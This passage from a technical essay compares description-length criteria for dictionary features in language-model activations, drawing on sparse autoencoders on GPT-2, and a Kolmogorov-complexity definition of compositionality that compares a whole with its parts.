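They compared three ways to describe an activation vector of 768 numbers from the language model GPT-2, using 7 bits for each number or strength:

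| Description | Active features | Dictionary entries | Bits per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Plain list of the activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The published figure for the last row, 13,993 bits, appears to be an error. It is the 1,999 bits needed to name the entry multiplied by 7, whereas the formula adds 7 bits. With the corrected figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin.

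As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also favors the autoencoder because its output is only approximate, explaining 93% of the variance in the activations. By the earlier formula for the value of a symbol, removing 93% of the squared error saves roughly 1,470 correction bits per vector if all the numbers vary equally. The code takes 1,405 bits, so using it in an exact description would save only about 65 bits per vector overall.

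To find the best dictionary, Ayonrinde and colleagues set an error limit, train autoencoders of different sizes that meet it, and round the strengths as coarsely as the limit allows. They keep the autoencoder with the shortest code. On handwritten digits, narrow dictionaries with many active features contained small fragments, and very wide ones contained nearly complete digits. The dictionary with the shortest code contained pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimizing only the number of active features would have favored the nearly complete digits.

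The same criterion helps decide whether a combination deserves its own feature. Suppose A and B are each present in 10% of vectors. The dictionary can hold two features, or it can split them into three: A alone, B alone, and both together. The table gives the average bits per vector needed to state which features are active:

| How often A and B occur together | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
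| 1% of vectors, as if independent | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of vectors | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting always reduces the number of active features, but it shortens the code only if A and B often occur together. Even then, the saving comes mostly from coding each feature separately. A language that accounted for how often A and B occur together would need about 0.68 bits with either dictionary, so the smaller dictionary would be better.

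### Why sums are more stable, and what they miss

Linear semantics leaves the researcher fewer modeling choices and also makes half of the search easy. If the active features and their strengths are known, a computer can find the best dictionary exactly by solving a least-squares problem. The researcher can also calculate the dictionary's description length from its size, without a learning curve. Searching for the dictionary, the active features and their strengths together is still hard. If each vector may use only one feature, with a strength of exactly 1, the task is k-means again, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

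Ayonrinde and colleagues restrict the semantics for another reason. They argue that people can understand an explanation only if they can understand each feature separately, so that explaining several features together amounts to explaining each in turn. This requirement rules out most nonlinear decoders and any simple rule by which one symbol changes the meaning of another. A dictionary can still describe such cases by giving every combination its own entry. With eight colors and eight shapes, that takes 64 entries instead of 16, so the representation looks less compositional than it would if the decoder could use such a rule.

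Sums can also waste bits when the rule is simple. They can reproduce the worked example even after a random rotation, which a product quantizer cannot do, but each symbol then needs a separate dictionary vector for each of its 16 positions. The residual quantizer uses the same semantics, which lowered C from 1.41 to 1.24.

Some parts span several directions. As an object rotates, for example, the representation of its angle may trace a circle in a plane. Naming two of 25,000 directions takes 29 bits, while naming one of 12,500 planes takes 14. The two strengths take the same number of bits in both cases. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tests dictionaries of multidimensional blocks, like these planes, on activations from the image network DINOv3. At a fixed error level, these dictionaries needed fewer bits than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested.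 Blocks of two to four dimensions worked best.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count the dictionary as part of the description. Ayonrinde and colleagues include it in their definition but neglect it for large datasets, and *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats it as shared infrastructure and leaves it out. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for every dictionary vector in use, which depends on the vector's largest strength and isn't a length in bits. At 8 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary takes about 154 million bits, as much as the codes for 109,000 vectors. Leaving out the dictionary makes little difference for billions of vectors, but for 1,000 vectors the dictionary would make up nearly the whole description.

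### Comparing a whole with its parts

The last alternative has no sentences at all. Elmoznino and Lajoie, in *Defining and quantifying compositional structure*, a blog post for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, develop a definition that Elmoznino had first proposed in a 2025 essay. Someone divides an object x into parts x_a and x_b. The degree of compositionality is then

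$$K(m_x \,|\, m_{x_a}, m_{x_b}),$$

which is the length of the best model of the whole, m_x, for someone who already has the best models of the parts.

The best model is the simplest of those that give the shortest two-part code. For 1,000 fair coin tosses, a fair-coin model and a model that stores the exact sequence both give a total of about 1,000 bits, so the fair-coin model is best. Without this preference for simplicity, any random sequence could appear to have a complicated model.

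The guiding example is a computer program and its library of reusable functions. Suppose two programs each calculate the length of a vector once. Writing out the calculation takes 190 bits, while defining a function for it takes 200 bits plus 20 for each call. Either program alone is shorter without the function, at 190 bits instead of 220. Together, the two programs need 380 bits without the function and only 240 with it. The library for the combined program therefore contains a 200-bit function that neither program's own library had, so the score is about 200 bits.

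The same reasoning applies to other data:

| Parts | Best model of the whole | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two images that share an object seen once in each | Gains a reusable model of the object | Above 0 |
| Cells under a microscope and the Rocky Mountains | The two separate models, side by side | Near 0 |
| Two images of similar cells | The same model as for one image | Near 0 |
| A throne, and images with chairs and royalty | Describes the throne using the other concepts | Above 0 |

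This score measures something different from C. Splitting the worked example into its first 500 and last 500 rows gives two halves with the same best model as the whole, so the score is near zero even though every vector consists of 16 reusable pieces. Splitting it into 16,000 pieces of four numbers gives pieces that are each too small to show the ten recurring patterns, so the model of the whole contains information that the models of the pieces lack.

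The rule of preferring the simplest model excludes the 350-bit table from the structure. A simpler model draws ten rows at random, chooses pieces from them and adds noise. The table's entries then count as randomness, along with the words and the noise, and the total description is no longer than before. Only the recipe, a few lines of code, counts as structure. The rule therefore settles ties between models, but it can classify the parts themselves as randomness.

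### Choosing the division and estimating the result

The score depends on how the object is divided, and Elmoznino says he is unsure which division to use. For independent rows, one option is to join random groups of increasing size and see how much new structure appears. For data that arrive over time, such as everything a person sees in a lifetime, one could join each new observation to all the earlier ones. As a general method, Elmoznino prefers to divide the object repeatedly into a tree, down to its smallest parts, and to choose the tree with the largest sum of scores. He gives several arguments for this method but says it is largely conjecture.

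Choosing the largest sum requires searching over divisions instead of sentences. If 1,000 rows have a fixed order, dynamic programming can find the best tree without trying every tree, but it needs the best model of each of the 500,500 runs of consecutive rows. If the order doesn't matter, any subset of rows could be a part, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

Elmoznino says that nobody can measure compositionality with this definition, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and no learning algorithm can always find the best model. He says researchers can still estimate it with compression and learning algorithms, but the essay contains no experiments. Estimating it would be harder in one respect than estimating C, which needs only the total lengths A and B. The new quantity requires the length of a model separately from the length of the data it describes, and prequential coding needs a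 heuristic to divide its total between the two.
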